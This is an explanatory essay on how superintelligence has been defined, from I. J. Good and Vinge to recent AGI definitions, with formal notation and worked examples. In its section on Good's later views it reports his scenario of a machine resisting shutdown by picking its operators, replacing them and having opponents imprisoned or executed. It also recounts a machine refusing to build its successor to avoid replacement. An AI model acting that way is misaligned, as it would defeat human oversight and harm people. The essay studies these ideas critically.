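# Definitions of superintelligence, from Good's ultraintelligent machine to Bostrom and the laws of 2026

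## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence is the usual name for an intellect, so far hypothetical, whose abilities far exceed those of humans. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote of superhuman intelligence, most influentially in *Technological Singularity* (1993). The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "superintelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

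The exact wording of a definition of superintelligence mattered little for a long time, but it matters more now. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly names superintelligence as the goal, and campaigners who had asked for a pause in AI development were asking for a prohibition by late 2025, in the Statement on Superintelligence. Nobody can obey or enforce a prohibition without knowing which systems it covers.

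Most definitions of superintelligence sound alike but lead to different conclusions when applied to a particular case. Each definition has to settle what kind of thing may qualify (the candidate), whom it must outperform (the comparator), at which tasks (the scope) and by how much (the margin).

### Four choices

Most recent authors assume the candidate for superintelligence is a computer program. But a simulated brain, a surgically enhanced person or a large company might also outthink an ordinary human, and authors disagree about whether to count these. Even with a program, it can be unclear what counts as part of the candidate. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, want testers to examine a whole AI system together with its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may not be separable. They admit that the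 same model then counts as more intelligent when engineers build better software around it. A definition also has to settle whether copies of a program count separately. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, allow millions of copies of one program running at once to count as a single artificial superintelligence (ASI).

A definition that compares a system with humans needs to specify which humans. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, so "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that theory should therefore drop such phrases altogether. That conclusion seems hasty, because an author can choose a reference point and state it. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would report what share of the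 sample a system outperforms, so that a reader can see whether it has passed the middle of the range or nearly everyone. Beating the top scorer would be a stronger test, but they point out that the uncertainty in a maximum score is hard to estimate.

Comparators also change over time, because people with better tools and textbooks can do more. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they fix the comparator, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

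Scope causes at least as much trouble. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's later book, points out that if the test is whether machines have taken over most people's jobs, farm machinery reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to work on farms. Most authors avoid this problem by restricting the scope to mental work, though they still have to say which mental work counts, and whether that includes daydreaming.

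A definition also has to settle whether "better than humans" means slightly better or far better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, distinguishes two grades of superhuman performance within a domain. A "weakly superhuman" machine beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" machine beats all humans by a significant margin.

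### The choices in symbols

Some notation makes the differences easier to see. Let *s* be the candidate and *d* a domain, meaning a class of tasks such as chess, contract law or teaching children to read. The score p(*s*,*d*) measures how well *s* performs in *d*, and higher is better. The highest score any human reaches in *d* is best(*d*), and the median human's score is typical(*d*).

"Better than every human" in a domain then becomes p(s,d) > best(d). "Better than humans" is looser, because a system can be better than humans while the best humans still beat it, just as dogs are bigger than cats although some cats outweigh some dogs. Its weakest natural reading is p(s,d) > typical(d). The scope goes in front of the inequality, as "for all d" or "for nearly all d". A margin adds an amount m to the human side, giving p(s,d) > best(d) + m.

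That last symbol, m, is hard to fill in because a chess rating and an exam mark have no common unit, so one value cannot serve for both. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts the gaps in a common unit. It sorts tasks into families, takes the average gap between the machine and a team of experts in each family, and divides it by the standard error, which measures how far chance could have shifted that average. A result of 2 or more counts as superhuman. But the result measures how sure a tester can be that the machine leads, while "far better" is a claim about how large the lead is. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the gap is a tenth of the spread between tasks, the machine scores 1 on a hundred tasks and fails, but it scores 10 on ten thousand tasks and passes.

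### "All" or "nearly all"

Suppose human intellectual work divides into twenty domains, and in each the best human scores 100 and the typical human 40. A definition of superintelligence has to settle whether a system qualifies if it scores 200 in nineteen domains and 50 in the twentieth, which might be knowing what to say to a grieving friend.

| Wording | In symbols | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every human at everything | for all d, p(s,d) > best(d) | fails |
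| Better than every human at nearly everything | for nearly all d, p(s,d) > best(d) | passes |
| Better than humans at everything | for all d, p(s,d) > typical(d) | passes |
| Better than humans at nearly everything | for nearly all d, p(s,d) > typical(d) | passes |

The system is the same in every row, but changing one word between the first row and the second reverses the verdict. Changing the required margin can also reverse a verdict. If the third wording required twice the typical score, the system would fail because it scored 50 and would need 80.

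The Kardashev-style scale contains both versions. One of its conditions for superintelligence is a superhuman margin in every family of tasks, and another is such a margin in at least 95 percent of them. The invented system would meet the 95 percent condition if its lead in nineteen of the twenty domains were large enough, but it would fail the stricter one. The paper acknowledges that the stricter condition makes the looser one redundant, but keeps the looser one "as a reminder".

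One reason to require superiority in "all" domains is that a gap in one can undermine the others, as when a brilliant planner cannot remember yesterday's plan. But taken literally, "all" excludes every possible system. Any careful adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, and no machine can do better, so p(s,d) > best(d) is always false in that domain. Yudkowsky's definition avoids this problem by requiring the machine to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain, where optimal means that nobody could do better.

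Definitions that require superiority in "nearly all" domains need no special clause for tic-tac-toe, since it can be one of the exceptions. But they do need a way of counting domains, and the count depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a system beats humans in nineteen domains out of twenty and fails only at consoling a grieving friend. If that domain is split into twenty kinds of consolation, all of which the system does badly, it wins in nineteen out of thirty-nine, just under half. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some power over the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party claiming human-level AI often picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set afterwards.

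"Smarter than any human" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean that a system beats each person overall, or that it beats the best person in every domain. Suppose a system scores 90 in each of twenty domains, and each domain has its own human specialist, who scores 100 there and 50 everywhere else. The system outscores every specialist in nineteen domains but is never the best in any domain, so it is smarter than any human only in the first sense. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar case, a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it doesn't meet their own definition.

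### Why a chess program does not qualify

Chess programs have been far better than people for years, so p(engine, chess) is well above best(chess). In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, after starting two pawns down. But the engine scores zero in contract law and in the other eighteen domains of the example. However well it plays chess, it fails a definition that requires it to beat the best human in "all" or "nearly all" domains, and it would still fail if it only had to beat the typical human.

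*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems on a grid that separates performance from generality. Performance runs from an unskilled human's level up to better than all humans. The chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are all at the top level, in a box labelled "Superhuman Narrow AI". Superintelligence is at the same level in the general column, and that box was empty. However, the word is sometimes used for narrow systems too. Bostrom has also written of "domain-specific" superintelligences, and *AI as IA* (2025) applies the phrase to AlphaZero and to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. "Narrow superhuman performance" is a less confusing name for what such systems achieve.

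Could an average replace the count of domains? With a careless scale, a chess program could slip through. If it scored 2,100 at chess and nothing elsewhere, its average over twenty domains would be 105, ahead of a person who scored 100 in every one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built an average that does not have this fault. They score an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, where an environment is any game or problem that pays out rewards, and add up the results:

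Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which corresponds to p(s,d). K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, so chess can add no more than its small weight to the sum, however well Deep Blue plays. Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments, and by this measure it ranks below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward before. Legg and Hutter add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

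Even in chess, whether a program is superhuman depends on how domains are counted. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out. Stockfish is superhuman if chess is treated as one domain, but if judging blocked positions is a separate domain, people are still better at it.

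### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. AGI is as broad in scope as superintelligence, but its comparator is an ordinary person and its margin is zero, so p(s,d) ≥ typical(d) for nearly all d. A system that scored 45 in each of the twenty domains would be an AGI but far from a superintelligence.

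Authors differ slightly on who counts as the ordinary person. Genewein and colleagues use the median human. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. A machine with that combined knowledge would already be superhuman.

With matching definitions, AGI is a step towards superintelligence, since any system that beats the best human also beats the typical one. But a system can qualify as a superintelligence before it qualifies as an AGI if the definitions don't match. If the typical human scored 60 instead of 40 at consoling a friend, the invented system, with its 50, would still beat every human at nearly everything, so one author may call it a superintelligence. Another author, who requires an AGI to match the typical human in every domain, would have to say that it is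 not yet an AGI.

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because AI models already are but lack generality. By the time such a system's weakest ability reaches the human median, its other abilities may be far past those of the best humans. The thresholds for AGI and superintelligence could then fall close together.

### The texts in order

- 1965: Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*.
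- 1983: a short essay by Vinge in the magazine *Omni*.
- 1993: Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March, and an article in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.
- 1998: the paper by Bostrom, in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- 2023 to 2026: company documents, forecasts, campaign statements, bills and government orders.

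## Good's ultraintelligent machine

During the Second World War, I. J. Good worked as a statistician at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where he and Alan Turing discussed whether machines could be intelligent. Good later told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that two things provoked him to write about the subject at length: the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network he evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how groups of brain cells might produce thought.

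In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper is dated 1965, though some bibliographies give 1966. Good based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964.

### What the definition requires

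Only a machine can meet Good's definition, although he also discussed other forms of high intelligence. He expected that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work might come from people and computers in very close partnership. He also mentioned whales. By one published count, a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain, and Good added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" He was evidently willing to apply the adjective to an animal, but a whale isn't a machine, and neither is a person working with a computer.

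Good compared his machine with every human being individually. It has to beat Newton at physics and Keynes at economics, but it does not have to beat a laboratory or a government department. Good did not specify what equipment the humans may use. He gave his machine command of a large electronic computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system, and a clever person would be harder to beat with the same equipment than without it.

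Good's definition covers "all" intellectual activities but does not list them. He expected the machine to translate languages, write fine prose and poetry at high speed, and design other machines, which suggests the range he had in mind. The definition does not require physical skill or consciousness, and Good treated whether a machine could feel pain as an open ethical problem. He made no exception for games like tic-tac-toe, where a machine cannot outplay a person who plays perfectly, but he presumably did not mean such games to disqualify every machine.

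Good's word "far" sets a margin, but he never specified its size or unit. In symbols, his definition is p(s,d) > best(d) + m for all d, where s must be a machine and m is that large margin.

A smaller difficulty is that "can" in Good's definition could mean "can now" or "can once taught". Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would need an education, much as a child does, with rewards for success and punishments for failure. A newly built machine might therefore have the capacity to outdo everyone while knowing almost nothing. It would already be ultraintelligent only in the second sense.

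### The papers of 1959 and 1962

Good cited three of his earlier texts for the explosion that ultraintelligent machines would set off, the oldest a book review from 1951, though History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits his 1965 paper with originating the idea.

Good had made most of the argument by the end of the 1950s. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) was a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued the following June. In it, he imagined a "good enough" machine that would cost perhaps 100 million dollars. People could then use it to design a better machine, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending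 on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good expected little warning. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no great use until it approached a "critical size", and that a great many exceedingly good ones would soon follow. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he hoped would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

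Others had come close to the same idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann. He described a critical size above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves, a process that could become "explosive". However, he was discussing complexity and did not mention intelligence. In 1951, Turing thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

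In the lecture, "good enough" means good enough to design a better machine, whatever else the machine can or cannot do, and no definition compares the machine with people. Good made that comparison in a short 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Good inferred that the hard part might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but one at the level of "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more. Its builders could educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design something larger and cheaper. Good expected this to lead to an "explosive" development in science, meaning progress far faster than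 any science had ever made.

The essay also raises the question of how to count linked machines, which the 1965 definition leaves open. Good expected machines to communicate with one another much faster than a human committee can by talking. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". If a thousand linked machines each did science about as well as a good physicist, and together far surpassed any physicist who ever lived, none would be ultraintelligent on its own, but the group might be if it counted as one machine. Good rather liked the idea of merging machines. He suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves, which he called "a possible route to world government".

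### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in one sentence and predicted an intelligence explosion in the next, so the explosion seems to follow from the definition. With its intermediate steps written out, his argument is as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
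3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. So it could design machines better than itself.
5. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. There is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two only because the definition covers "all" intellectual activities. If it allowed exceptions, machine design could be one of them. A machine could then surpass everyone at law, medicine and poetry but be a mediocre engineer, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Bostrom's later wording, "virtually all", allows such a machine.

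Good's 1965 definition is stricter than necessary for his argument, however. A machine that far surpassed people only at designing machines, and not at law, medicine or poetry, would be enough, provided that its successors inherited the skill. This is close to what Good had said in 1959 about a machine that was merely "good enough". The strictness would make no difference if nobody could design minds well without understanding language, science and much else, because the narrow machine would then be impossible. But that is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the definition.

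The fourth step assumes that a far better designer than any human should be able to improve on a machine that humans designed. But Good compared the machine with individuals, and a large organization would presumably build the first one. A machine could far surpass each of a thousand engineers at design and still do worse than the thousand working together for ten years. Good may have meant "far" to cover this difference. Alternatively, people could build many such machines and link them, as Good had proposed in 1962.

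A machine that could design its successor might decline to do so. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not wish to be put out of a job. He thought this no great obstacle, because such a machine could still gradually add new parts to itself until it had changed "out of all recognition". His answer works for a machine that dislikes being replaced, but not for one that prefers to remain as it is.

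The last step of Good's argument is the weakest, because his definition compares a machine with people, whereas an explosion depends on how each machine compares with the one before it. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of an article by the philosopher David Chalmers, treats this step as a separate premise that a machine that has improved its own intelligence will then be even better at improving it. That may be true, but it is an additional claim about how much each improvement helps with the next.

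A made-up scale shows why the size of that help matters. Suppose the best human designer scores 100, the first ultraintelligent machine scores 200, and the successor it designs scores 250, a gain of 50. Let r be the ratio of each later gain to the one before.

| Ratio r | Scores of successive machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200, 250, 275, 287.5, … | never passes 300 |
| 1 | 200, 250, 300, 350, … | grows steadily without limit |
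| 1.2 | 200, 250, 310, 382, … | grows by more each time |

For any r below 1, the scores approach 200 + 50/(1 − r), which is 300 when r is 0.5. In all three rows, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it could, but the gains grow only in the third row.

Even then, the pace of progress depends on how long each design takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, the gains in the third row are 50 points in one year, 60 in the next two and 72 in the four after that. Progress per year falls from 50 points to 30 to 18, even though each design brings a larger gain than the last. An explosion requires the gain per year to keep rising for a long time, and Good's definition has no bearing on whether it would.

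In 1962 Good had at least acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", which would leave computers fast and useful but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion would then lie with specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, and that if there were, it might last only until the bred geniuses got to work on it. A ceiling at that height would prevent ultraintelligence altogether. Even if there is none, there could be a higher ceiling that would stop the explosion after it had begun.

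In a note to the same essay, Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into organizational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. That would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make us top-heavy and that smaller neurons might be too noisy to communicate. Being top-heavy would not be a problem for a machine, so Good's optimism has some support if the limit on human intelligence is mostly of that kind. If the limit is organizational, it may apply to machines too.

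One of the volume's editors added a further doubt in square brackets after the essay. Some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one today, but the worry still applies to machine design, where the difficulty could grow with each generation faster than the designers improve. Good mentioned none of these doubts beside his 1965 argument, where he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

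Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" is more secure than his prediction of an intelligence explosion, because an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people by definition, even before it designs anything. In the first row of the table, the machines stay below 300 and there is no runaway, but the best human is still at 100.

### The last invention

Good's most quoted conclusion, which he drew from the explosion, is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He wrote "need" rather than "will", so people could go on inventing if they enjoyed it. They would no longer have to, because inventing is one of the intellectual activities at which the machine surpasses everyone.

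The sentence ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the sentence nearly always omit this condition. History of Information, for example, ends the quotation with a full stop after "make". Good himself left the condition out in the conclusions of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make and gave the intelligence explosion as the reason.

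Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is necessary because his definition covers only what the machine can do. Two machines could be equally ultraintelligent while one helped people and the other ignored them. The condition is also a strange one to rely on, because a machine that was not already fairly docile would have no reason to explain honestly how to control it, and Good did not expect people to know how without that explanation. Vinge, who quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, objected that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool.

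### Cost and value

Good's guesses about cost give the best clue to how far above human intellect he meant an ultraintelligent machine to be. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

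On this view ultraintelligence is not far past the human level, at least in cost, so by "far surpass" Good cannot have meant something unimaginably remote. He did not say why doubling the budget should be enough. His guess depends on the method that produces the first human-level machine still working when someone applies more of it. The same assumption is explicit in the summary of Chalmers, where a method is "extendible" if pushing it further yields a more intelligent machine. Direct programming and machine learning would probably qualify, but copying a human brain might not. Bowden's "usual method", human reproduction, does not qualify, because parents cannot get a child as intelligent as Newton by spending twice as much on a pregnancy.

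Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine to decide whether it would justify the expense. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine is by definition worth far more, and he proposed a value of one "megakeynes", a million times Carter's figure, or 10¹⁷ pounds. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about 100 million pounds, before seeing the machine work.

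Good added a serious qualification to the joke when he said of the machine's value that "the sign is uncertain". A machine that far surpasses Keynes at economics can help or damage an economy far more than Keynes did. The definition therefore implies a large effect but not necessarily a positive one, though Good hoped it would be positive. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he also listed the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

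### The forecast

Good made several forecasts, not all of the same thing. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if people could build one within a century at all. That gives a range from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. The 1962 essay dated the whole development, including the explosion, to 1978, "for what it is worth". Good was more cautious about the date but more definite about the event in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, which said that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century and that it would transform society in an unimaginable way.

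The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Even Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Good had been too hopeful about hardware, among other things. He was sure that by 1980 large computers would run at a billion pulses per second, a speed that ordinary processors reached only around 2000. He also could not have known how much work it would take to make a machine with enough parts think.

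Good was more accurate about what the machine would be like. He expected a very large artificial neural network whose units worked in parallel, that learned partly from reward and punishment and had a strong command of language. This is a fair description of today's leading AI systems, except that he also suggested connecting the neurons by miniature radio.

The missed date does not refute Good's argument about the explosion, which concerns what would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed. Nobody had built one by 2000, so the argument remained untested. His guess about doubling the cost was also untested, because it assumed a human-level machine as its starting point and none existed.

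### Good's later view

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and called for an association to deal with the dangers. He was now less inclined to rely on docility. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good considered the proposal that people should simply be ready to switch off the power. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

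But Good still hoped that the machine might solve the problems it created. In 1982 he asked whether philosophers would have to settle the basic questions of ethics before anyone could design an ethical machine. After 2,500 years they were nowhere near doing so. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it those questions. This approach has the same weakness as his 1965 condition, because people would have to trust the machine's answers before they had settled what a trustworthy machine would be.

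By 1998 Good was much gloomier. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year, he wrote a biographical note in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat quotes it from a copy he got from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In the note, Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover, and he compared humanity to lemmings. He now thought the sign he had called uncertain in 1965 was probably negative, but he did not withdraw the definition or the claim that such a machine was possible.

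## Vinge's superhuman intelligence and the limit of prediction

Vernor Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea the following January in a 900-word column for *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own". Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. Vinge compared the change to the centre of a black hole, in a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*.

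A singularity in physics is a point where a theory's equations stop giving sensible answers. General relativity predicts one at the centre of a black hole. Around it is the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot cross from the inside, so nobody outside can see in. Vinge named his idea after the singularity, although his subject, how far ahead people can see, is more like the horizon. In 1998 he explained that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He thought the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he did not mean.

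Vinge's evidence in 1983 came from his own trade, science fiction. He believed the singularity already troubled science fiction writers because it prevented them from working out a realistic interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead, he thought, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

### Four candidates

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his paper of 1993, Vinge expected technology to create entities with "greater than human intelligence". He listed four ways in which this might happen:

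- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- People and computers become so closely joined that the users may reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Good's definition would include the computers but not the enhanced people or the people joined to machines. Vinge thought these other routes deserved more attention. In his view, building up from human minds would very likely be easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he suspected that the Internet might bring on the Singularity first. The singularity in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* also seems to come from human minds, which a technology like telepathy joins into a group mind, as Hal Finney pointed out in a message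 that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted. In his later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge added another route, "fine-grained distributed systems", in which a great many small computers work together.

Vinge put "awake" in quotation marks and did not define it. If it means conscious, it adds a condition that Good's definition lacks, and it excludes a computer that outthought everyone but had no inner experience. But by 1998 Vinge found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no greater than a human's. Such a mind would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, since most of its superiority would come from processes it was unaware of. If so, it is hard to see why being awake should affect whether the mind counts as superhuman.

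### "Greater than human"

Vinge held all four candidates to the same very loose standard. He did not list the tasks at which an entity has to be better, or say how much better it has to be, so his standard lacks both the "all" and the "far" of Good's definition. In symbols, it is p(s,d) > best(d), or perhaps only p(s,d) > typical(d), with no margin m and no indication of how many domains it covers. Vinge was slightly more definite in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions. He spoke there of machines "smarter than any human", which suggests best(d) rather than typical(d).

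Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. If superhuman intelligence meant outscoring people without computers on written tests, it would already have existed in 1993. Vinge clearly did not believe that the Singularity had happened, so he must have had a wider range of tasks or a larger margin in mind. He distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, but he never said how much faster or better a mind had to be to count as superhuman.

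The biological route also makes it unclear which humans a superhuman intelligence must surpass. If a treatment made someone far cleverer than Newton, that person would presumably still be human, and no human can be cleverer than every human, themselves included. The comparison works only if "human" means a human without the treatment. Humans who use computers raise the same problem, which Genewein and colleagues avoid by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010, whereas Vinge named no date.

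### What Vinge took from Good and von Neumann

Vinge quoted Good's definition in full and credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway". But Good's argument for the runaway depends on the word "all", which Vinge's own wording lacks. An entity that fits Vinge's phrase "greater than human" might therefore be unable to design machines well.

Vinge relied on an analogy instead. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which works only by trials in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. The analogy gives some reason to expect faster progress, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating, because a single large jump in speed would fit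 it just as well.

Vinge complained that Good did not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are tools for rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison proves less than it seems to, since rabbits did not design people and had no say in what people want. Vinge could himself imagine a "willing slave" a thousand times as capable as its owner in every way, which would grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He left the passage about it out of *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version. He did not expect such a servant because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would lead people to build the rivals. This argument is about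 what people are likely to build, and a superhuman tool remains possible under Vinge's definition.

He also remembered advice from Good, though he could not find its source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called this "Meta-Golden Rule" a wonderful, paradoxical idea and said that most of his friends did not believe in it. It is hard to say what a superior gains by following it.

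Vinge found the word "singularity" in an older text. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word may be his rather than von Neumann's. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and turn to "entirely different things".

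Vinge noticed the difference. For him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. Yet in a 2001 interview he credited von Neumann with the idea that the future would become unknowable, which is more than Ulam reported. People can know that their way of life is about to end and what will replace it, as villagers do when engineers are about to flood their valley for a reservoir.

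### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants believed that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute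 far more than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that there might then never be a Singularity, only very powerful hardware that nobody could improve further.

By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. He invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" to describe a future in which the Singularity never arrives. Under this law, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware, so each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programming remained a branch of deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's law. If builders of very large systems turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the Singularity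 was likely. Today's leading AI systems, which learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers, look much more like the second case.

At the end of 2026, four years of the window remain, but Vinge's loose standard makes the forecast hard to score. A system that beat every human in nineteen domains out of twenty would fulfil the forecast on one reading of "greater than human" but not on another.

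### Three claims about prediction

What Vinge did describe, repeatedly, was the effect of superhuman intelligence on people who try to look ahead. In 1993 he wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". In the *Wired* interview he explained that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Such phrases can express at least three claims:

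- **Actions:** people cannot predict what a superhuman intelligence will do next.
- **Effects:** people cannot predict what the world will be like as a result.
- **Understanding:** people could not make sense of it at all, even afterwards and with a patient explanation.

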